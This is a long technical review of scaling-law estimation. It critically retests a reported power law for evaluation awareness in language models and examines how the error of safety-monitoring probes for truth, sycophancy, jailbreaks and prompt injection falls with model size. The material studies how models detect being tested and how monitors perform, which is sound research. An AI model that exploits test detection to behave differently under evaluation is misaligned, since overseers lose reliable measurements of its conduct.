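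Hoffmann's exponents differ by 0.06, which helps a little in separating the two terms. But over a 15-fold range of sizes, the ratio between the terms changes by only 18%, which noise in the losses easily hides. Kricheli and colleagues measure the difficulty of separating the terms by the condition number, the ratio of the variance of the worst-determined combination of A and B to that of the best-determined one. They prove that it grows as 1/(a − b)² as the exponents a and b approach each other.

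They also offer a test that researchers can apply before training any models. Researchers calculate k^−b for each planned ratio k, using a value of b from earlier work. The design passes if the variance of these numbers is at least (1 + m)²/100, where m is the average of their squares and 100 is the largest acceptable condition number. With b = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 give 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance is 0.0151 and the threshold is 0.0123, so the design passes. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail, with a variance of 0.0061 against a threshold of 0.0128. The test is approximate, so an exact calculation for the planned model sizes is more reliable and may give a different result.

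Of 24 published designs, 11 passed, including Hoffmann's. Three of the 13 failures used a single ratio. Most of the others missed the target by less than fourfold. Kricheli and colleagues say these designs only weakly determine the split between model size and text, but do not consider the fits unusable. They recommend choosing two ratios far apart, such as 20 and 400, dividing the runs evenly between them, and spacing the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. Researchers who have only one ratio should report the combined constant rather than separate values for A and B.

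Kricheli and colleagues tested how much the design matters by training models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One design used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so its ratios varied much more. Fits to the narrow design had a higher average R² on their own training runs (0.985, against 0.953 for the wide design) but a lower one on runs outside both designs (0.837 against 0.932). In one case, the best N grew as C^0.36 in the Chinchilla fit to one design and as C^0.68 in the fit to the other. These exponents differ by more than Kaplan's and Hoffmann's.

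The wide design won 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, but these reuse the same training runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,500 independent tests. Evidence from larger models is weaker. When Kricheli and colleagues drew subsets of equal size from ten public sets of runs, the more varied subsets won only half of the comparisons. The algebra for a single ratio holds at any scale, but it is still unclear how much a wider spread of ratios improves forecasts for large models.

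### Missing details and differences between runs

Readers often can't check for any of these problems. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or the models. Most don't test their law in any meaningful way. Of those that do, most compare its forecasts with models larger than those used in the fit.

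Li and colleagues also refitted laws to three sets of runs, changing one decision at a time. Every decision they tried affected the result. For large budgets, fitting only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18, while fitting only those with at least 22 gave one above 22. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the best ratio a lot.

Part of the difference between two models is due to chance, because training starts from random weights. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) report in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that a new random start can change the final loss by up to 4%. They note that the changes developers adopt in training methods usually make at least that much difference. The variation must be far smaller in carefully controlled suites, because Videau and colleagues' law has an average error of only 0.33%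 on the runs inside its grid. Researchers studying an internal property usually have only one released model per size, so they can't separate the effect of the random start from the effect of size.

A single unusual model can spoil a fit. Choshen and colleagues found that including one particular model from Pythia, a family of open models, made forecasts worse, and that cross-validation on the smaller models didn't reveal the problem. They consider five models "a safe bet" for forecasting loss and think more are better, even if the extra ones are small.

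### What loss has that most internal proxies lack

The main advantage of studying loss is that researchers can choose N and D for each model and hold the text and architecture fixed. This control let Kricheli and colleagues diagnose and repair the D = kN problem. Most studies of internal properties use already released models, so the researchers can't vary tokens independently of size. Under the Chinchilla law, this limitation is harmless only if every model in a family has seen the same amount of text, because B·D^−b is then a constant that adds to the floor.

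Loss is also a smooth measure. It averages over a very large number of predicted tokens, so it has little sampling error and registers small improvements. Scores with a threshold can miss small improvements. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card for one of Marin's Delphi models, reports that benchmark accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, even while the model's probabilities for the right answers improve steadily. Marin therefore fits its scaling law to the probabilities and uses a second, S-shaped curve to convert them into accuracy. Researchers don't routinely measure a similar smooth quantity underlying the AUROC of a probe's best layer, and an AUROC computed from a few hundred test prompts also has noticeable sampling error.

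Laws for loss have a record of successful forecasts. Choshen and colleagues collected losses for 485 models and estimated more than 1,000 laws, each time predicting the largest model of a family from smaller ones. The best laws typically had errors of about 4%, while assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%. In three families, laws fitted to only the four smallest models predicted the largest to within 10%. Results were worse when the researchers borrowed the constants for size from other families. For OPT, a family from Meta, forecasts made this way for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15% to 37%, depending on the size of the starting model.

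Marin's Delphi forecast is the most impressive. Before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, Marin published a prediction of its final loss, made with 300 times less compute than the training run. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the prediction. But the smaller Delphi runs are one of the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits whose predictions differed at least 14-fold in compute when extrapolated about as far beyond the data. So the quality of the fit to the smaller runs could not have shown in advance that Marin's prediction would be accurate.

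## Evaluation awareness: a reported power law and its retest

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (September 2025), Chaudhary and colleagues reported that this ability grows as a power law in model size, across models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Two later studies measured it with nearly the same proxy in other models and found no power law.

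### How the probe works

The probe comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who used it on a single model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Chaudhary and colleagues applied it to models of many sizes:

1. Take 203 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair ask the same question, for example whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, and end in opposite answers ("Yes" and "No").
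2. At each layer, subtract the average activations for the answers that indicate ordinary use from the average for those that indicate a test. The result is a direction, one per layer.
3. Run the model on 400 different prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half the prompts belong to tests and half to ordinary use.
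4. Score each prompt by how far its activations point along the direction, averaged over all its tokens.
5. Calculate the AUROC at every layer and keep the layer where it is furthest from 0.5.

An AUROC of 0.2 therefore counts as much as one of 0.8. The reason is that the direction comes from the answer token alone, but the score averages over the whole prompt, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean "test" in every model.

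For Llama 3.3, Nguyen and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. A random direction at the same layer gave 0.517. Classifying the prompts by length gave 0.584, and counting special characters gave 0.598. A classifier can therefore score almost 0.1 away from 0.5 on this benchmark without using any information from inside a model.

### What the power law rests on

Chaudhary and colleagues draw a smoothed trend line on their scatter plot but give no exponent, R², confidence interval or table of scores. The workshop listing links to code, but neither it nor the team's forum post summarising the paper adds results. A smoothed line follows the points whatever their shape, so it can't show that a power law fits better than another rising curve. The caption gives a logarithmic scale only for size. If the vertical axis is linear, a straight line on this plot would be a log-linear fit.

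The number of models is unclear too. The abstract reports 15 models from four families, but the text names only ten: five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The other five may be Qwen 2.5 models, which the main plot leaves out.

If the plot has these ten points, a straight-line fit would depend heavily on the smallest and largest models. The 0.27-billion-parameter model would have a leverage of 0.53 and the 70-billion-parameter model 0.33, against an average of 0.2. Gemma 3 is the only family with more than two sizes, and Chaudhary and colleagues call its largest model an outlier. The height of a point also depends on choices unrelated to model size, such as the chat template (the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply). When they ran gpt-oss-20b with three templates, the default gave a much higher peak than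 the other two.

They left out Qwen because of its "anomalous awareness patterns", which they linked to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. They disclosed the decision and plotted the Qwen scores in an appendix. But they excluded Qwen based on the same scores the study set out to explain. The forum post by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, opens with a future-tense abstract, apparently from an earlier plan, that proposes to look for the trend in "the Qwen and LLaMA families". If that was the plan, the exclusion is a bigger problem, because the main result omits one of the two families chosen for the test after it failed to show the trend.

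The plot omits Qwen, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that size matters more than family. Qwen's scores don't rise with size, which makes them the best evidence against that conclusion.

### Why the best layer favours large models

Larger models usually have more layers, so scoring each model by its best layer gives larger models more chances of a high score. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80.

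Suppose the activations carry no information about testing. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC at one layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((200 + 200 + 1) / (12·200·200)) = 0.029.

If L layers were independent, the median of the best distance would be the value d for which

P(|AUROC − 0.5| < d)^L = 1/2.

For 18 layers, each layer must stay within d with probability 0.5^(1/18) = 0.962, so d is 2.08 standard deviations. For 80 layers, the probability is 0.991 and d is 2.63 standard deviations.

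| Independent layers | Median best distance from 0.5, with no signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 |
| 18 | 0.060 |
| 80 | 0.076 |

A power law through the last two values, at 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, has an exponent of 0.04. Noise alone would therefore produce a slight rise with model size.

The real effect is smaller because each layer adds to the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and 80 layers amount to far fewer than 80 independent tries. Selection raises every point and tilts the line a little, but it can't account for distances of 0.2 or 0.3, which are common in these studies. Researchers could avoid the selection effect by choosing the layer on half of the prompts and measuring the AUROC on the other half. They could also shuffle the labels and repeat the search to see how high the best layer gets by luck. The random direction that Nguyen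 and colleagues tested can't show this, because they tried it only at the layer they had already picked.

### Eleven models in three families

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, using the same 203 pairs and 400 prompts. Manek also asked each model whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from real use. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

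| Model | Size (billions) | Peak AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
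| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

Qwen's peak AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers, while Gemma 2's declines throughout. With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, which is too small to explain Qwen's drop from 0.792 to 0.690 or Gemma 2's from 0.756 to 0.586. The gap between the two largest Qwen models, however, could easily be noise. The largest Gemma 2 model scores no higher than prompt length did for Nguyen and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter model has the highest score in the table, which also exceeds the 0.816 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

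The best layer also varies with model size. In Qwen 2.5, it is near the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but among the first two layers at 14 and 32 billion. Chaudhary and colleagues had also found early peaks, at layer 2 in the 32-billion Qwen and layer 3 in the largest Gemma 3, and suspected that training on benchmark questions caused them. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction at an earlier stage of processing. In either case, a plot of peaks compares early layers in some models with late layers in others, and these may respond to different features of a prompt.

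To test the suspicion about training data, Manek gave each model the first 60% of 50 SAD questions and compared its continuation with the real ending. The overlap was low for every model, from 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Qwen's was not meaningfully higher than that of the other families. All the models also found the SAD questions harder to predict than similar questions from the same benchmark, whereas memorisation should have made them easier. These checks are small, and the comparison questions partly overlap with the tested ones. The results count against Qwen having memorised this benchmark, but it could still have learned a lot about AI testing in general from its training text.

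The probe's peak AUROC is also nearly uncorrelated with the models' accuracy (−0.09 across the 11 models). The 1-billion Llama has the strongest probe signal, but its accuracy is at chance, though only 60% of its answers were usable. Gemma 2 is the only family in which both measures fall together.

### The same exclusion, the opposite law

Manek doesn't report a log-log fit, but the table contains enough to calculate one, with AUROC − 0.5 as the proxy:

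| Models in the fit | Number | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | −0.16 | 0.31 |
| Without the largest Gemma 2 | 10 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 only | 6 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Without Qwen 2.5 | 5 | −0.41 | 0.97 |

In the fit to all 11 models, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from −0.34 to 0.02. This rules out a steep rise across these families but doesn't establish a decline, because the interval includes zero. Much of the apparent decline comes from a single model.

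The last row shows that leaving out Qwen, as Chaudhary and colleagues did, turns scattered points with no clear trend into a close power-law fit with the opposite sign to theirs. Among the five remaining models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each larger model scores lower. Unrelated data would reach an R² of 0.97 with five points only about three times in a thousand. Someone who saw only these five models would have good statistical grounds for concluding that awareness shrinks with size, though that probability doesn't hold if somebody chose the models by looking at their scores. Fitting each family separately, as Wu and Wei do for probe error, would at least have shown that the families disagree.

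The retest also has weaknesses. None of Manek's models appears in Chaudhary's main plot, which uses Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 rather than Manek's Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Manek's models range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, which excludes the two models with the most leverage on the original trend. Adding Nguyen and colleagues' result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to the fit shrinks the exponent to −0.08 and R² to 0.09.

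Manek's proxy also differs slightly from that of Chaudhary and colleagues. Manek kept the highest AUROC, with ordinary use as the positive class, and ignored layers far below 0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues measured distance from 0.5, so they would count an AUROC of 0.2 at one layer as a distance of 0.3. Some of the low scores in the table, including that of the largest Gemma 2, might rise if distances below 0.5 also counted.

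Manek's results are strong evidence against a power law that holds in every model family, but they can't rule out that evaluation awareness rises with size among the ten models in the original plot.

### Thirty-six more scores

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of scores. It applies the same kind of probe to part of the SAD task, in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and lists the peak and average AUROC over layers for 36 runs. A log-log fit to the 36 peaks has an exponent of −0.015 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.06) and an R² of 0.004. Across that interval, a model ten times as large would have a distance between 19% smaller and 15% larger. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because several runs use the same model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off.

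These scores support Chaudhary and colleagues in one case. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (trained further to follow requests, and used in the original study), the peak rises from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion. A power law through these three points has an exponent of 0.22 and an R² of 0.99. But it would reach the maximum possible distance of 0.5 at about 100 billion parameters, so it couldn't forecast much beyond the largest model in the original study.

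The rise disappears with small changes to the measurement. In the base versions of the same models, before instruction tuning, the peaks were 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696. Nayan and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned versions on a second set of prompts, designed so that their format doesn't reveal which ones are tests. Those peaks showed no trend, at 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728.

The two retests agree about Llama 3.2 but disagree about Gemma 2. Both found a steep drop in Llama 3.2. Manek reports a fall from 0.873 to 0.694, and Nayan and colleagues report one from 0.860 to 0.696 in the instruction-tuned versions. Manek's table shows Gemma 2's peak falling as the model grows from 2 to 9 billion parameters, but Nayan and colleagues found that it rises in both the base and tuned versions. Even a trend within one model family can depend on details of the set-up that neither paper varied.

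The 36 peaks have a mean of 0.73, while the 36 layer averages have a mean of 0.53, barely above chance. In many models the average is below 0.5, so some layers must rank the prompts the wrong way round. Scoring layers by their distance from 0.5 would treat this reversed ranking as evidence of awareness.

Behavioural tests give slightly more support to the idea that evaluation awareness grows with model size. When Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to classify chat transcripts as tests or real use, the AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning made a bigger difference, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Models that did well on this task did not tend to have strong probe scores (the rank correlation was −0.11).

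Other writers have nonetheless relied on the power law. A forum overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, presents it as established and infers that the problem will probably get worse with scale. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which appeared two months after Manek's retest, cites the power law as a reason to think evaluation awareness won't go away.

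### What the probe responds to

Even a clean trend in the probe score wouldn't establish that evaluation awareness grows with model size. Tests tend to look different from ordinary requests, and a probe may detect only that difference in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the users' messages as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as tests, but it classified none of a set of conversational test prompts as tests.

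Training a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and format cut the false alarms to 7.2%. This suggests the activations contain information beyond format. However, the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources.

This experiment doesn't apply directly to Chaudhary's probe. The 203 pairs behind the probe have the same wording apart from the answer, so format can't have created the probe's direction. Format can still affect how the 400 SAD prompts score along that direction, and a larger model might represent format more clearly.

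Another result from Nayan and colleagues makes the proxy harder to interpret. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the direction from the prompt pairs reaches 0.707 at its best layer, while a probe trained on SAD prompts themselves reaches 0.996. The model's activations therefore separate the two kinds of SAD prompt almost perfectly, and the lower number measures how well a direction learned from one set of prompts transfers to another. This transfer could improve or worsen with model size even if the information in the activations stays the same.

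The probe detects something that affects behaviour. Heidari and colleagues built a similar direction from 16 pairs of prompts and found a best-layer AUROC above 0.7 in all six models they tested, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters. Steering the activations towards the "test" end made most of the models they steered more likely to say they were being tested. Without steering, the probe score for a prompt was almost useless for predicting whether the model would say so. In the two models they measured at successive stages of training, supervised fine-tuning raised the AUROC of both while their size stayed the same.

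### Peaks and averages in a study of introspection

In a related study from July 2026, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain test whether a model can detect a change to its activations. They show it ten sentences, add the activation pattern of a concept to the tokens of one sentence, and ask which sentence it was. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They repeat this at every third layer and at several strengths, then report the accuracy for the best combination of layer and strength and the average over all combinations. They also train the models on the task and measure the average again.

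| Llama model | Average | Best combination | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.6% | 15.4% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 100% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 100% | 28.3% |

Before training, a power law fitted to the averages has an exponent of 0.27, and one fitted to the best scores has an exponent of 0.92. Three points are far too few to trust either exponent, but the gap shows how much the result depends on whether averages or best scores are used. The best scores make introspection seem to appear suddenly between 1 and 3 billion parameters and be complete from then on, while the averages show it growing slowly and still weak at 8 billion.

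Luck in choosing among layers can't explain a score of 100% when guessing gives 10%, so the peaks are real. But the two larger models both reach the maximum score, so peaks don't distinguish them. The averages avoid this problem, but they cover many layers and strengths at which no model detects anything, so they depend on which combinations the researchers include. The peaks also depend on the set-up. In a separate test with five sentences and a wider range of strengths, the two larger models peaked at about 65% and 88%, even though guessing would be right more than 10% of the time.

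Hahami and colleagues also checked their proxy for introspection before comparing model sizes. Earlier work had asked models a yes-or-no question: whether they noticed an inserted thought. In the 8-billion Llama, inserting a concept made "yes" more likely for any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shifts on the introspection question and on unrelated questions had a correlation of 0.999, so the yes-or-no test measured no introspection in that model. An earlier study had found no such bias in much larger Claude models. A scaling plot based on this test would therefore have compared a general tendency to agree in small models with something closer to introspection in large ones.

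They conclude only that introspection generally, but not always, improves with size across the six models they tested. Training reversed that order among the three Llama models, so that the smallest had the highest average, more than three times that of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

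## Safety probes: power laws tested on the next larger model

The reported power law for evaluation awareness did not reappear when other researchers measured different models. Wu and Wei tested their own power laws in their study of safety probes, released in October 2026. They fitted the laws to the smaller models of a family, forecast the probe error of larger ones, and compared the forecasts with measurements.

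### Six datasets and two probes

Existing safety datasets were poorly suited to the task because their wording often reveals the correct label. On the 14 public datasets where Wu and Wei could check this, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of the 14, a probe needed only 32 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of 0.90, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better.

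They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label.

| Task | How the two examples in a pair differ |
|---|---|
| Truth | A statement gives the right fact or a wrong one, such as the wrong branch of the military for a named person |
| Sycophancy | The assistant agrees with a user's false claim or with a true one |
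| Policy violation | The same content appears with a rule it breaks or a rule it doesn't |
| General harm | A harmful request or a harmless near-copy |
| Jailbreak | The same kind of request pair, inside text that pushes the model to comply |
| Prompt injection | The same kind of request pair, inside data such as an email or a web page |

Each dataset has at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples. The tasks overlap: the sycophancy task reuses the facts from the truth task, and the last two tasks reuse the general-harm requests. So agreement across all six is weaker evidence than agreement across six unrelated tasks would be.

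The main results cover 20 base models from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on each model. The last-token probe is linear and reads one layer at the final token of the prompt. The other, CC++, reads every layer at every token and classifies by the highest smoothed score. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has about 100,000.

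### Error against size

On the truth task, with a million labels, the CC++ probe's error (1 − AUROC) falls from 0.18 in the 0.5-billion Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the 72-billion one. The fit through all seven sizes is

E = 0.15·N^−0.22,

with N in billions and an R² of 0.94. No model's error is more than 0.012 from the line. The exponent's standard error of 0.02 gives a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.17. Each doubling of size therefore cuts the error by somewhere between 11% and 17%.

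Wu and Wei give a much narrower 90% interval, from −0.225 to −0.205, which they got by resampling the three training runs of each probe and refitting the line. This accounts for random variation in probe training but treats the seven models as fixed, so it leaves out their scatter around the line. The interval from the standard error includes this scatter, so it is the better guide to how precisely seven models determine the slope.

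They plot error because the AUROC can't exceed 1. Under the fitted law, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters raises the AUROC by about 0.02, and going from 36 to 72 billion raises it by about 0.01. Both steps remove 14% of the remaining error, but on a plot of the AUROC the second looks like the start of a plateau.

The choice of measure also changes the forecast. With the AUROC's distance from 0.5 as the measure, as in the evaluation-awareness studies, a power law through the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models has an exponent of 0.07 and reaches a perfect score at around 450 billion parameters. The power law for error gives an AUROC of 0.96 at that size.

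Wu and Wei tested whether the error has a floor by fitting two rival forms that include one, adapted from the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws for training loss. The estimated floor was zero on five of the six tasks and never above 0.002. But for prompt injection, the 90% interval for the floor reaches 0.033 under one of these forms, while the fitted error of the largest model is about 0.041, so most of that error could be error that larger models would not remove.

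### Error against the number of labels

A second law describes how the error falls as the number of labels, D, increases. With very few labels, the probe is near chance, at an error of 0.5. With many, it approaches the level given by the size law, written E(N) below. The formula multiplies the gap between these two by the share of it that remains after D labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B / (B + D·√N).

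B is a constant, about 3,400 for CC++ on the truth task in Qwen2.5. The gap has halved when D = B/√N, so larger models need fewer labels. When Wu and Wei fitted this halfway point separately for each model, it fell from 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to 240 at 72 billion.

As an example, take the 14-billion model, which has 14.8 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels:

1. The size law gives E(N) = 0.15·14.8^−0.22 = 0.083.
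2. The gap to chance is 0.5 − 0.083 = 0.417.
3. The remaining share is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000·√14.8) = 0.081.
4. The predicted error is 0.083 + 0.417·0.081 = 0.117.

This agrees with the measured curve, which reaches 0.15 at 3,700 labels and 0.10 at 17,000. The law is much less accurate for the 32-billion model. It predicts that about 1,400 labels would bring the error down to 0.20, but the probe needed 4,700, more than the 14-billion model did. Over all 70 combinations of model and label count, the law's predictions are typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115.

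The square root of N is a convenient choice that the data only loosely support. Across the seven models, the halfway point falls with model size with an exponent of −0.51 (standard error 0.15, 95% interval about −0.9 to −0.1). When Wu and Wei fitted the power of N separately for each family instead of fixing it at 0.5, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 for CC++ on the truth task. This barely improved the forecasts, so they kept the square root. The last-token probe needs one more constant because its error falls more gradually as labels are added.

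### Forecasts for larger models

The main test uses the three model families with at least four sizes. For each task and probe, Wu and Wei fitted the power law to the smallest three or more models and forecast the error of the next larger one. Of the 72 forecasts, 48 were for Qwen2.5. The power law was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models, with error plotted against log N, was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

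But 0.02 is a wide margin when the error is already small. On general harm, the fitted error of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models is only about 0.01, so even a forecast of zero would count as correct. An appendix uses a stricter standard, under which a forecast must be within 25% of the measured error. It also adds a simpler forecast, that the next model's error will equal that of the largest model in the fit. The power law met the stricter standard in 52 of the 72 cases, this no-change forecast in 35, and the line through the last two models in 31.

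The 72 cases share models and data, and the fits to three, four, five and six sizes overlap. Wu and Wei allowed for this by resampling whole combinations of probe, task and family. The power law's lead over the no-change forecast is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 39. This is good evidence that the power law forecasts better than assuming no change, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how much better.

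Neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, so forecasting beyond the next size is a harder test. Wu and Wei also fitted the law to only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and used it to forecast the other four, for 11 combinations of probe and task.

| Model forecast | Size relative to the largest model in the fit | Power law within 0.02 | No-change forecast within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.5 times | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
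| 14 billion | 4.8 times | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 32 billion | 11 times | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 72 billion | 24 times | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

For the next larger model, the power law predicts no better here than assuming no change. It does better from the second larger size onwards, and it stays accurate even for a model 24 times as large. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the trend continues beyond the fitted models, but it comes from a single family, and the study tests no forecast beyond 72 billion parameters.

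Forecasts of the full label curve are less accurate. Of 702 forecasts for the next larger model, 47% were within 0.02. They are also a less independent test. Wu and Wei say they recorded each forecast before measuring the larger model, but they chose the formula for labels by comparing six candidates on all seven Qwen2.5 models. The larger models therefore influenced the choice of formula, though their data weren't used to fit its constants.

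Wu and Wei also used the laws to predict which of two ways of reaching a target error, collecting more labels or switching to a larger model, would give the smaller product of parameters and labels. The predictions were correct in 33 of 45 cases. The best alternative method, switching to a larger model once extra labels stop helping, was correct in 26. But they kept only cases in which both options reached the target and the measured products differed at least twofold. A safety team wouldn't know in advance whether its own case met these conditions.

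Their worked example shows that the laws can lead to the right choice even when their forecast is inaccurate. The laws, fitted to models of up to 7 billion parameters, predicted that the 7-billion model would need 14,900 labels to reach an error of 0.13. It needed 16,000 just to reach 0.15. The predicted costs of the two options differed by only 6%, but the 14-billion model, which had the lower predicted cost, was indeed cheaper.

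### Each family has its own slope

The error falls with size in every combination of task and family, for both probes. That makes the direction of the trend far more secure than it was for evaluation awareness. The rate varies a lot, even for the same probe and task. These are the results for CC++ on the truth task:

| Family | Sizes | Largest model relative to smallest | Exponent | Error multiplied by, per doubling |
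|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 times | −0.216 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 times | −0.405 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 times | −0.335 | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 times | −0.104 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 times | −0.174 | 0.89 |

The OLMo-3 line has only two points, which is too few to test whether that family follows a power law. Wu and Wei refitted the law to every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes to see how much a short range can distort the slope.

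| Neighbouring sizes in the fit | Number of fits | Range of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −0.572 to +0.081 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.284 to −0.102 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.246 to −0.169 |
| 5 | 3 | −0.235 to −0.175 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.205 to −0.201 |

With only two sizes, the error can appear to rise with N. The slope stabilizes at about four sizes spanning a tenfold range, though the longer runs share most of their models, so their slopes would be similar anyway. The slopes for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 are within the range that short runs of Qwen2.5 produce, so these families may not differ from Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have steeper slopes than any comparable Qwen2.5 run.

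Part of Gemma-4's steepness may come from how Wu and Wei count parameters. They include the embeddings, so the smallest Gemma-4 model, E2B, has about 5 billion parameters, not the 2 billion in its name. Counting it as 2 billion would stretch the family's size range to about 15-fold and flatten the exponent to roughly −0.2, close to Qwen2.5's. Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar problem. The last-token probe has an error of 0.044 on a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The family's size law predicts 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the active count.

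The exponent depends as much on the task as on the model family. In Qwen2.5, the exponent for CC++ ranges from −0.16 on policy violation to −0.41 on sycophancy and general harm. A team therefore can't reuse an exponent from another family or task, and has to measure several of its own smaller models first.

Probe error also depends on training. In OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on the truth task fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released model. Based on the slope for that family and probe, achieving the same drop through size alone would take a model about 27 times as large. Instruction tuning also lowered the error at every size of Qwen2.5. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error of the tuned versions in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. Companies deploy tuned models, so they would need to fit the laws to those.

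### What probe error measures

A team that only wants a working monitor can use probe error as a direct measure of how well the monitor works. Probe error is a proxy when it is used to draw conclusions about the model, such as that larger models represent truth more clearly or rely on it more. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* used probe scores as a proxy by treating higher scores as greater awareness.

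The power law for the truth task may partly reflect how many facts a model has stored, because a probe can hardly detect whether a statement about an obscure person is true if the model never learned the fact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied 14 models and found that the structure of the truth signal depends on what a model knows. The more facts a model couldn't produce, the more a full linear probe outperformed a single truth direction.

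The sycophancy dataset is a partial check, because Wu and Wei kept only facts for which a tuned version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. The error still fell with size, and more steeply than on the truth task, which suggests that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. But a model answering yes or no at random would pass the filter one time in four, so the small model may have guessed right on some of the remaining facts.

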